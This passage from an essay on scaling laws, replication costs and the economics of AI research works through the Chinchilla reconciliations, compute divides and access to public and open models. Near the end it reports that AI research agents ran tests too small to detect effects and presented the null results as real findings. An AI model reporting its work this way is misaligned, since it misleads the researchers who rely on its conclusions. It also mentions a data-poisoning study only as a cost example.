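To test the result, they trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a different mixture of text, and these changes probably account for some of the gain.

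Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result mainly to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for nearly all their runs, lowering the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens, and had used the loss partway through a run to estimate the result of shorter training. This makes short training look worse than it is, and could have distorted the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the wrong schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the exponent.

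### Parameters that were missing from the count

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a different cause. Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up most of a very small model, out of both model size and compute because the relation between size and loss looked cleaner without them. But this also excluded the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each possible token and takes a lot of calculation.

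For example, the smallest and largest models used by Porian and colleagues had 5.2 million and 902 million parameters, a factor of 174. If 20 tokens per parameter is right at both sizes, the data also grows by a factor of 174 and compute by 174², so the exponent is 0.5. If the last layer isn't counted, the same models have 0.33 million and 826 million parameters, a factor of about 2,500. Compute then seems to grow by a factor of 2,500 × 174, or 435,000, and the exponent becomes 0.60.

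Pearce and Song simulated this error across the whole range of model sizes in the 2020 study. They used the loss formula from the Chinchilla study to generate training curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and left out the embedding parameters. The curves gave an exponent of 0.74 with the published version of the formula and 0.78 with a later correction, both close to the 2020 study's 0.73.

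They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Even with four learning rates per model, the training took only about 1.3e17 FLOP. At the usual prices, that much compute costs less than 20 cents, though models this small use chips inefficiently.

Five tiny models are weak evidence on their own, and the simulation assumed that the Chinchilla formula was correct, so it could show that the two studies were compatible but couldn't independently confirm the newer one.

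### Three corrections in sequence

Porian and colleagues trained new models at roughly the scale of the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues. They first imitated that study's settings, then corrected them one at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size on two collections of web text.

| Experiment | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings close to the 2020 study | 0.84 | 0.86 |
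| Counting the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate's fall to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer and batch size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The starting point is above the well-known 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw data gave an exponent of 0.88. They got 0.73 by using a formula to adjust for their batch size, which they had noticed was inefficient.

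The second correction concerned the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. In the 2020 study it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens in total, an eighth of that warm-up. Small models therefore needed extra text just to get past the warm-up. This inflated the best amount of data at small budgets, so that amount seemed to grow little as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

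The third correction concerned tuning. At about 524,000 tokens per step, a 5-million-parameter model finishes its 100 million tokens in only about 200 steps. Porian and colleagues used about 41,000 tokens per step for that model and 1.3 million for the largest. They also adjusted the learning rate and how far back AdamW's running average of squared gradients reaches.

Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation for the discrepancy turned out to be mostly wrong. Matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the last experiment reached 0.50 without any fall. (A falling learning rate is still worth using because it gives a lower loss.) Their explanation could be read as including the warm-up, which did matter, but their evidence concerned only the fall. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still attributes the discrepancy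 to measurements taken early in training.

The two reconciliations also differ on how much the missing parameters matter. These parameters explain nearly the whole gap in Pearce and Song's simulation, but only 0.13 of the 0.34 change in Porian and colleagues' experiments on RefinedWeb. This is partly because Pearce and Song tried to reproduce the adjusted figure of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw figure. The simulation also included far smaller models, in which the last layer makes up a larger share of the parameters.

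### Whether the first study needed more compute

The 2020 study mainly needed better analysis and tuning. The last experiment on each dataset took 1.54e20 FLOP, and the tuning runs, which served both datasets, took 2.04e20. Together, the tuning and one experiment would cost about $500 at the usual prices. Outside estimates of the compute for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs are roughly 300 to 1,600 times higher than the compute for the tuning and one experiment.

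The corrected small runs also extrapolated well. The largest budget in the main grid was about 2.6e19 FLOP. When Porian and colleagues extended their result to Chinchilla's budget, more than 20,000 times larger, the predicted model size was within 15% of Chinchilla's.

But Porian and colleagues knew in advance which exponent would agree with the later study. Each correction has its own justification, but a team without that knowledge could easily have stopped at 0.60, after fixing two real errors. The full project also took more compute than its final version, since all the experiments in the paper together used 3.0e21 FLOP and 22,300 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

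More compute could also have helped by making errors in the experimental setup matter less. As models grow, the last layer becomes a negligible part of the total, a fixed warm-up becomes short relative to the run, and the loss depends less on exact tuning. More than half of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' had fewer than 100 million. The larger runs could give nearly the right exponent before anyone had identified all the errors in the smaller ones.

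### A fit that stopped too early

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method had its own error. Its exponent of 0.46 was close to 0.50, but at Chinchilla's scale the fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the other two methods. Its uncertainty range was also remarkably narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) wanted to check the fit but didn't have the original data. The original paper included a chart with a coloured dot for each run, stored as a vector image, which records the exact position of every dot. They calculated each model's size and compute from the dot's position, and its loss from the dot's colour. The scale had only 256 colours, so the losses were accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five with unusually high losses.

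Refitting the formula to the other 240 runs gave an exponent of 0.513 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods. The range of uncertainty was about 50 times wider than the published one. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a range as narrow as the published one would take about 600,000 runs (50² × 240), and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

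A lead researcher on the original study confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too soon. The program adjusts the formula's numbers until the error stops falling noticeably. The team had averaged the error over all runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look tiny. To measure uncertainty, they had repeated the fit on random subsets of the runs, but those fits also stopped close to where they started, so the answers looked far more consistent than they were.

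A second, simpler problem was that the paper rounded β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source files. For a typical run with 100 billion tokens, this makes the part of the loss that depends on data about 13% too large.

The 2022 paper had reported that the third method favoured smaller models than the other two. The difference was largely due to a software error, but Hoffmann and colleagues had reasonably attributed it to a slight bend in the data, combined with a fitting method that gave less weight to small runs.

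With the correction, the formula is approximately

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The formula gives an estimate of how much compute the first rule wasted. Gopher's predicted loss is about 2.00, and a model of the best size could reach it with half of Gopher's compute. Matching GPT-3's predicted loss would take about 60% of its compute, and matching Megatron-Turing NLG's would take about a third. These estimates are rough because the formula describes DeepMind's models and text. It also fits poorly for runs with very few tokens per parameter, so the waste for Megatron-Turing NLG could be larger.

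### How wrong the parameter counts could have been

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another inconsistency in the 2022 paper, which lists the number of layers, their widths and the total parameters for 50 models. They recalculated the totals with a standard formula, and none matched the published figures. The largest difference was 15.2%. A modified formula, with five blocks of parameters in each attention layer instead of four, matched 44 of the 50.

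They refitted the loss formula with all three sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter each time. It fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, but the uncertainty was too large to say much about this trend.

They then introduced deliberate errors. Multiplying every model's parameter count by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because a fixed amount matters more for a small model. When they subtracted about 40 million parameters, nearly all of the smallest model's total, α fell to about 0.2. With the corrected value of β, this gives an exponent for model size of about 0.65. The 2020 study's omission of embedding parameters was a similar error and pushed the exponent in the same direction.

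Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla rule. Their results suggest that errors in the parameter counts are not a reason to doubt it. But they only refitted the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered and trained no new models, so they couldn't test whether the rule holds for other text or architectures.

### Bias in the parabola method

The second method became the most popular of the three because it needs only simple curve fitting. Meta used it to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method can give a wrong answer even with perfect data.

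A parabola rises equally steeply on both sides of its minimum, but the real curve is symmetric only if α and β are equal. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the reducible loss is 41% above its minimum for a model 16 times too small, and 37% above it for a model 16 times too large. A parabola fitted to this lopsided curve will have its minimum slightly to one side of the true minimum.

Czech and colleagues generated noise-free data from the published Chinchilla formula and applied the parabola method. The exponent was correct because the estimated optimum shifted by the same amount at every budget. But the intercept, which sets the number of tokens at a given budget, was off by 4.1% when the models ranged from 1/16 to 16 times the optimal size, and by 0.3% when they ranged from half to twice that size.

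The correction was larger for real data. Czech and colleagues recovered data on the Llama 3 runs from a published chart and fitted it with both the parabola method and the full loss formula. For a budget of 3.8e25 FLOP, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than the full formula, and therefore a smaller model. If the full formula is right, following the parabola method's recommendation wastes 6.5% of the compute.

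They estimate the waste at $1.4 million, with a range of $412,000 to $2.9 million, and say they assumed 50% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. The estimate seems too low. If an H100 does 1e15 operations per second, 6.5% of the budget would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.7 million.

Most of the 6.5% came from particular real runs that were poorly centred on the best size or whose curves were too flat to locate it. The shape of the parabola caused only 0.2% waste when Czech and colleagues simulated data with Llama 3's nearly equal exponents, even though they deliberately placed the runs off-centre. When they removed the problem runs from the real data, the two methods nearly agreed. Similar filtering of the Chinchilla study's data reduced the estimated waste at Chinchilla's own budget from 37.9% to 12.5%.

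These figures assume that the full loss formula gives the right answer, but Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that it often fits much worse than other methods. They also point out that it has little theoretical support, and recommend training a small neural network to predict the loss from model size and data instead. To settle how much compute Meta wasted, someone would have to train a second model of that scale with the recommended allocation, which would cost over $50 million at the usual prices.

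Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced the gap between the 2020 and 2022 exponents with models that had only two layers and read 100 tokens at a time. The gap again depended on whether they counted the embedding parameters. In other preliminary experiments, muP seemed to use parameters more efficiently than the standard setup, which would mean that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute.

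### What 20 tokens per parameter leaves out

The rule also depends on having enough suitable text. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues found 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of it. When new text is scarce, training a smaller model on repeated text can use compute about as well as training a larger model, according to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026).

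Even with unlimited text, the rule minimises only the compute used in training. Developers who also count the compute needed to run the model train on far more text per parameter than the rule recommends, as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes. Among Meta's small models, the first Llama was trained on about 143 tokens per parameter, Llama 2 on 286 and Llama 3 on 1,875. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter.

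By the 20-token rule, SmolLM3 is very inefficient. The corrected formula predicts that a model with 14 billion parameters could reach the same loss with 280 billion tokens and 2.3e22 FLOP, less than an eighth of SmolLM3's training compute. But the larger model would need nearly five times as much compute for every token it generated. After about 8 trillion tokens of use, SmolLM3 would have used less compute for training and use combined. The formula is only a rough guide at ratios this far from 20 tokens per parameter, and the comparison leaves out that SmolLM3 can run on much cheaper hardware.

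## Who can repeat an expensive experiment

The compute needed to check a finding depends on which part of the experiment is repeated, and few people can afford the most expensive checks. Researchers corrected the Chinchilla formula by refitting it to points from a published chart, which takes only a laptop. Finding out why the rule before Chinchilla was wrong took new training runs.

### Three ways to check a result

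A reanalysis uses the original data, such as the final loss of every run, to recompute a result. A re-evaluation tests the original models again. A retraining repeats the training from the start.

| Check | What it needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Measurements from each run | Faulty fits, wrong arithmetic, error bars that are too narrow | Faults in the runs or the tests |
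| Re-evaluation | The trained models | Lucky test scores, flawed questions, unsuitable prompts | Lucky seeds, poorly tuned baselines |
| Retraining | Compute, training text, code and settings | Lucky seeds, uneven tuning, some software faults | Faults copied along with the code or text |

In the poisoning study with 72 models, reanalysis, re-evaluation and retraining require very different amounts of compute. A reanalysis needs a spreadsheet with 72 rows. Re-evaluating one of the 13-billion-parameter models would mean running 300 test passages with and without the trigger phrase, which takes about 8e15 FLOP at 500 tokens per passage and 2 operations per parameter per token. Training the same model took 2.6 million times as much compute.

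Some questions about a model can only be answered by training other models. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and researchers initially credited its success to its contrastive loss, which rewards the model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) point out in *$100K or 100 Days* that more controlled experiments, published in 2023, showed that researchers had given the loss too much credit. Someone had to train comparable models in a different way to learn why CLIP worked well, because testing CLIP again could only have confirmed that it did.

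Even retraining a model can repeat a mistake. Anyone who had rerun Hugging Face's faulty training program for SmolLM3 on the same number of chips would have reproduced the fault. A team that writes its own program avoids this, but if its result differs, it has to work out which of the many differences between the programs is responsible.

### What academic researchers can afford

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used the term "compute divide" for the gap between large companies and non-elite universities. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, measured a similar gap using a list of 650 notable models. Among the models that used the most compute for their time, the share from academic teams fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.

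The gap between industry and academia is now wider. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia. According to Epoch AI, the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

These figures show who can build the largest models, but many findings about training concern much smaller ones. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers what hardware they could use for an experiment. A typical answer was four GPUs for a few days, and 85% had no budget for renting more. The sample is small and was recruited through word of mouth and social media. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still quotes what appear to be the same figures more than two years later, which suggests that newer surveys are scarce.

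Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long published models would take to retrain on such hardware. With four A100s, the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take 41 days using default software settings, or 18 days using the fastest settings they found. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days even with the fastest settings.

The 18-day estimate is probably too optimistic. The researchers timed a few steps and multiplied, so they made no allowance for crashes. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND approximation of training compute, finishing in 18 days would require the chips to run at about 90% of their top speed. The 41-day figure corresponds to about 41%, which is much more believable.

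Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes less than three days on those four chips, running at 41% of their top speed. When scores vary by half a point between seeds, detecting a half-point gain takes 32 runs, or about three months, which a patient university group can manage. But the 14 runs proposed earlier to settle the dispute over Muon at 7 billion parameters would take about five years on the same chips.

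Outsiders often can't even estimate what retraining a model would cost. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined thousands of conference papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that only about one in six gave the number of GPUs used. The study also surveyed authors. Of the 140 papers with both a published GPU count and one reported in the survey, 46% had a higher count in the survey. Some of the extra GPUs may have been used for experiments left out of the papers.

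### What public computers add

Public supercomputers provide some of the missing compute. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, offered awards of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours in a call that closed in January 2026 (UKRI, 2025). A smaller award provides up to 10,000 GPU-hours (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). The table compares the larger award with some experiments from earlier sections, assuming that the award's chips are about as fast as H100s.

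| Experiment | GPU-hours | Within the large award? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 runs comparing Muon and AdamW at 7 billion parameters | 57,000 | Yes |
| One more run of each version in the alignment pretraining study | 80,000 | Yes |
| All 72 poisoning models | 175,000 | No |
| SmolLM3's main run | 276,480 | No |

The computers are large enough for all four. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 chips, according to the OECD, so the whole machine could retrain the 72 poisoning models in about 32 hours. But a team that wants to repeat an experiment has to compete with teams that want to try something new. In its guidance, UKRI asks how a project could advance current understanding, and emphasises new users and "disruptive thinking". A replication could qualify, but it would probably be at a disadvantage.

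Competition for public compute may also increase. An official evaluation, described in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), found that 43 universities had run 414 projects on the UK's public AI supercomputers. Capacity was sufficient during the period the evaluation covered, but there were signs that demand was beginning to exceed supply.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US pilot programme, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. But access to national research computers has been uneven, with researchers at the most research-intensive universities using roughly three quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023. An official at the National Science Foundation, which runs the pilot, told a public meeting that the agency "will be priced out of" the very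 highest end, as reported in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*.

Many universities elsewhere have far less compute. One shared facility in India, described in Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand*, has 24 A100s. Retraining the 72 poisoning models there would take more than two and a half years at 40% utilisation.

### Open models as shared instruments

Open projects make findings cheaper to check because someone else has already paid for the training. EleutherAI, the research group that made Pythia, published 154 copies of each model saved during training, along with tools for reconstructing the exact order of the training text. Researchers who want to know when a model learned a fact can test those copies and look up what text it had been trained on by then. They can also start a new experiment from a saved copy, as Souly and colleagues did when they corrupted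 a few hundred steps of Pythia's training. The OLMo and DataDecide releases also include models from partway through training.

Training logs help outsiders find faults that can't be explained from the finished model alone. In Marin's account of its 32-billion-parameter model, for example, the model scored about 22 percentage points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, near the end of training. The engineers traced the low score to Dolmino, a collection of training text released by the Allen Institute for AI. The part they used contained the test questions. They had changed their software to leave out the file with those questions, but an older copy was still on their computers.

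Training on the questions lowered the model's score, when it should have raised it, because the collection had them in a different format from the standard test. The test includes special marks around calculations, and the model assigned those marks a very low probability. An outsider with only the finished model could have noticed the strange score and tried other formats, but would have needed the training text to find the cause.

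The engineers also found that their method of shuffling the text could put similar passages in successive batches. They fixed both problems and repeated the final stage, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. By the 6ND estimate, the repeat took about 2.1e23 FLOP, which would cost almost $290,000 at the usual prices.

Marin inherited the test questions from a resource that many other teams could also download, so they could have inherited the same flaw. Shared models carry a similar risk. Besiroglu and colleagues found that by 2021, 65 papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had studied Google's language model BERT or a close relative. When many teams study one model, a peculiarity of its training text can affect all their conclusions, so their agreement is little evidence about other models. The early studies of reinforcement learning that relied on Qwen had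 this problem.

Researchers can reduce the risk by repeating a finding on a second open model family, but they have few to choose from. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, only four came with open-source training code.

### Results on closed models

Companies often let outsiders use a model through a paid online service without releasing the model itself. This was the most common arrangement in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models. Outsiders can then re-evaluate the model by sending it questions, as long as the company keeps the same version available. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to such systems, lists programmes for outside researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some services also allow fine-tuning, which Souly and colleagues used for their side experiment with GPT-3.5.

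This access isn't enough to check what caused a model's behaviour. Suppose a company reports that new training text made its model less likely to deceive users. Outsiders can measure how often the finished model deceives users, but to test the claim they also need a version trained without the new text. Tice and colleagues could compare four versions of their alignment pretraining model. Customers of a closed model usually get only the finished version, and only the company can train the versions needed for comparison.

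Claims about how a company built its model are even harder to check. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this. To check the time saved, an outsider would need internal records and an estimate of how long the work would have taken without GPT-5.6 Sol.

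Besiroglu and colleagues recommend independent audits and supervised access for researchers. An auditor with access to the logs could reanalyze them, which would catch wrong arithmetic or selectively chosen runs. The auditor could also ask the company to train two small models, one with the disputed change and one without. This would take much less compute than repeating the full run, but the result might not hold for the large model. The audit would also depend on the company handing over complete records.

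Outsiders can instead test the same idea on open models. If it fails on several of them, that is good reason to doubt that it holds generally, but the company's result could still be correct for its own model.

### Checklists, challenges and refutations

Peer review does little to replace these checks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line of a paper. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

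In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to submit code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that nearly three quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, up from about half the year before. It is hard to say how much the checklist contributed, because the code policy arrived at the same time and sharing code was already becoming more common. Hao and colleagues found that conferences which require authors to report their hardware tend to get more complete information. These changes are useful because they make results easier to check, but they don't show that anyone is checking them.

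Reproducibility challenges invite volunteers, many of them students, to repeat published experiments. Volunteers can only choose experiments they can afford to run, so the challenges are poorly suited to results that took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that conferences have no robust way to correct mistaken papers after accepting them, and that critical work needs a respected place to appear. They include a sample submission that challenges a prominent paper from a 2025 conference.

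A track like this would give researchers a reason to do checks that currently earn them little credit. But reanalyses take far less compute than retrainings, so most submissions would probably be reanalyses, and expensive results could still go unchecked. If the track accepted only successful refutations, researchers who confirmed a result would have nowhere to publish, and some critics would look for any setting in which a method fails. Conferences could avoid this by accepting a study's design before the researchers know the result, but someone would still have to pay for the compute.

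### What AI agents can repeat

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a long task, such as writing and running code. They could in principle do much of the checking. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether they can reproduce machine learning papers without the original code. The best agent in the original study scored 21%, but it used a model from 2024, and current models are far more capable.

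Running this benchmark in full takes so much compute that its developers also offer a version that only judges whether the agent's code looks correct, without running it or comparing the results. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small subset of that version. A high score on this subset shows that an agent can prepare a replication, but not that the original finding is true.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder task: answering the research questions from two unpublished papers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and GPU credits. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results, knowing that an AI had produced them, and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

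These were open research questions, and repeating a published experiment should be easier because someone has already chosen the design. But the agents also ran tests too small to detect a modest effect, then presented the lack of an effect as a real finding, and this is one of their failures that would matter a great deal in a replication. If agents produced thousands of replications like that, many correct results would seem not to replicate.

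If agents become reliable at this, they will mostly save labour. Even if an agent did all the engineering for free, retraining the 72 poisoning models would still take about $350,000 of compute. Better engineering can lower that cost somewhat. Khandelwal and colleagues made training about four times faster on average by testing nearly 3,000 configurations, a kind of search that agents could also do. But the biggest change would probably be in reanalysis and re-evaluation, where labour is the main cost.

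### What particle physics does differently

Particle physicists also do experiments that hardly anyone can afford to repeat. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on the same ring. Separate teams built them to different designs, and each team analyses the collisions in its own detector. In July 2012, both teams announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV, which turned out to be the Higgs boson. A fault in one detector couldn't easily explain both results.

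Two teams can still both get a misleading result by chance. In December 2015, both reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at around 750 GeV, a possible sign of another new particle. The excess disappeared when the collider produced more data the following year. The two detectors also share a collider, so a fault in the beam could affect both, just as a fault in Pythia's training text could affect every team that studies Pythia.

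When two experiments disagree, it can be hard to tell which one is wrong. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *Changing Order* (1985), with the physicist Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves as his example. Other teams built detectors and found nothing, but Weber's supporters could reply that those detectors weren't good enough. To know whether a detector works, you need to know whether it should have found waves, and that was what the two sides disagreed about. Collins called this circularity the experimenter's regress.

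Disputes about training methods can get stuck in the same way. When Marin's 32-billion-parameter model became unstable, the engineers tried switching its optimizer to Muon, but the run eventually failed. They concluded that they probably needed more time to tune Muon. That is reasonable, but a supporter of any method can say the same after any failure, including in the dispute over Muon's speedup.

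Researchers can sometimes resolve this by first reproducing the disputed result and then changing one thing at a time, as Porian and colleagues did with the 2020 rule for model size. This is much more convincing than reporting a different number, but it requires detailed knowledge of the original experiment and enough compute for every step.

The comparison with physics is imperfect because the Higgs boson has the same mass in both detectors, while Muon's true speedup over AdamW may differ from one training recipe to another. Two careful teams can therefore report different speedups and both be right. Anyone can also copy a trained model at almost no cost and test it again, which is an advantage over physics, where researchers can't rerun a particular collision.

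Checking a result is also much cheaper in machine learning than in particle physics. ATLAS and CMS each cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs to build, and retraining the 72 poisoning models would cost less than a thousandth of that. But physicists secured the money for a second detector before anyone knew what the first would find. A team that wants to repeat a training experiment usually has to get the compute after the result is out, often from funders who would rather support something new.

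## How costly findings spread and what is lost on the way

Most teams use expensive findings without repeating the experiments behind them. The Allen Institute for AI used about $4.8 million of compute to develop the mid-training recipe for Olmo 3, and anyone can now copy the recipe in a minute. Because findings cost far more to produce than to pass on, companies have reason to hide their own and copy their rivals', and hardly anyone has reason to pay for the same experiments again.

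### Why findings are hard to sell

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats research as the production of information, which often costs very little to transmit. Society gains most from an existing finding if everyone can use it for free, but then its producer can't recover the cost of the research by charging for the finding.

Selling a finding is also difficult. Buyers can't tell what it is worth until they know it, and by then they have it without paying. The first buyer can also pass it on to others. Using a finding in a product partly reveals it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents give only partial protection. In Arrow's example, someone discovers through elaborate tests that a metal resists high heat. An inventor who then tests chemically related metals is using that discovery, but a patent law that made the inventor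 pay for it would be impossibly complicated.

Arrow concluded that a free market will probably produce too little research. Suppose the 72-model poisoning study, which cost $350,000, was worth $50,000 to each of 20 AI companies. Together they would gain $1 million, but none would have paid for the study alone.

The economist Richard Nelson made a related argument in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he still thought that basic findings should be public, but he put more weight on a further reason. Nobody can reliably predict which approach to a technical problem will succeed, so progress depends on many groups trying different approaches. If one owner controls a basic finding, fewer groups can build on it.

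If these arguments apply to AI, we would expect companies to keep their expensive findings secret, rivals to repeat each other's experiments, and companies that are behind to save money by copying the leaders.

### What companies keep secret

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the number of training tokens and the training compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three, along with the architecture, the hardware and how OpenAI had put together the training data, citing competition and safety. Hugging Face notes that leading companies often keep their optimizer settings secret too. Alibaba's Qwen team has released many models for anyone to download but doesn't discuss its settings, so releasing a model doesn't necessarily share much of what the company learned while making it.

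Secrecy is far from complete, though. DeepMind published the 20-token rule even though its competitors could use it immediately. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek openly released its reasoning model R1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Arrow's argument leaves out some benefits of openness, such as attracting users and researchers.

Nobody can measure how much secret work companies duplicate, but duplication happens even in open research. GoogLeNet and VGG, two well-known image recognition networks, were developed independently by different groups at about the same time. Duplication can also be useful. Wen et al. and Semenov et al. compared many of the same optimizers in the same year, and their disagreement drew attention to the effect of batch size.

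### How much followers save

Copying a product is usually cheaper than inventing it, but rarely free. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long, Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original. In many of those cases, the inventor had practical know-how that its patents didn't reveal.

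These figures include factories and marketing, so they don't apply directly to AI. But a company that copies a training method also has to pay for its own training run, and it may need many experiments to get the method to work.

Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies followed within months. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1 at 4e24 FLOP and guesses that o1 was at perhaps 4e25.

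Followers can also train their models on the answers of a leader's model, which is often called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes 7.7e20 FLOP, or about $1,100 at the usual prices, not including pretraining the model or generating the answers. One such model, based on Qwen2.5, scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. Distillation gives a follower much of the leader's ability without showing which training choices produced it.

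In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months. A final training run may take around three months, so developers of open models are probably already working on similar ideas before each closed model is released. The actual lag may be longer than it looks, because developers can tune a distilled model to do well on particular benchmarks.

If followers could skip the search for good methods, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu checked this against the spending shares described earlier. MiniMax's share for final runs is higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and each estimate is very uncertain.

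Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially when the followers publish their methods, and leaders can refuse to sell access to their best models. Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow the gap severalfold without closing it.

### Settings passed from team to team

Developers usually start with a recipe that has worked for another team. Alibaba based its first Qwen models on Meta's Llama architecture, and Moonshot AI based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face recommends this because a team that starts with a new design has to rediscover problems that others have already solved. Its rule is to change the recipe only after testing that the change helps.

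The rule preserves a working recipe, but also settings that nobody tested properly. An inherited learning rate may have been a quick choice early in another project. Testing every setting would take far too much compute, especially because the best value of one often depends on the others.

AdamW's settings have hardly changed in years. According to Hugging Face, Meta and DeepSeek each kept the same values through three generations of models. One setting, β2, determines how many recent steps the optimizer's running average of squared gradients covers, which is roughly 1/(1 − β2). The usual value for language models is 0.95, or about 20 steps. The original Adam paper suggested 0.999, or about 1,000 steps.

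The GPT-3 paper already used 0.95, which it lists in an appendix without any experiment comparing it with other values. OpenAI may well have run such experiments privately.

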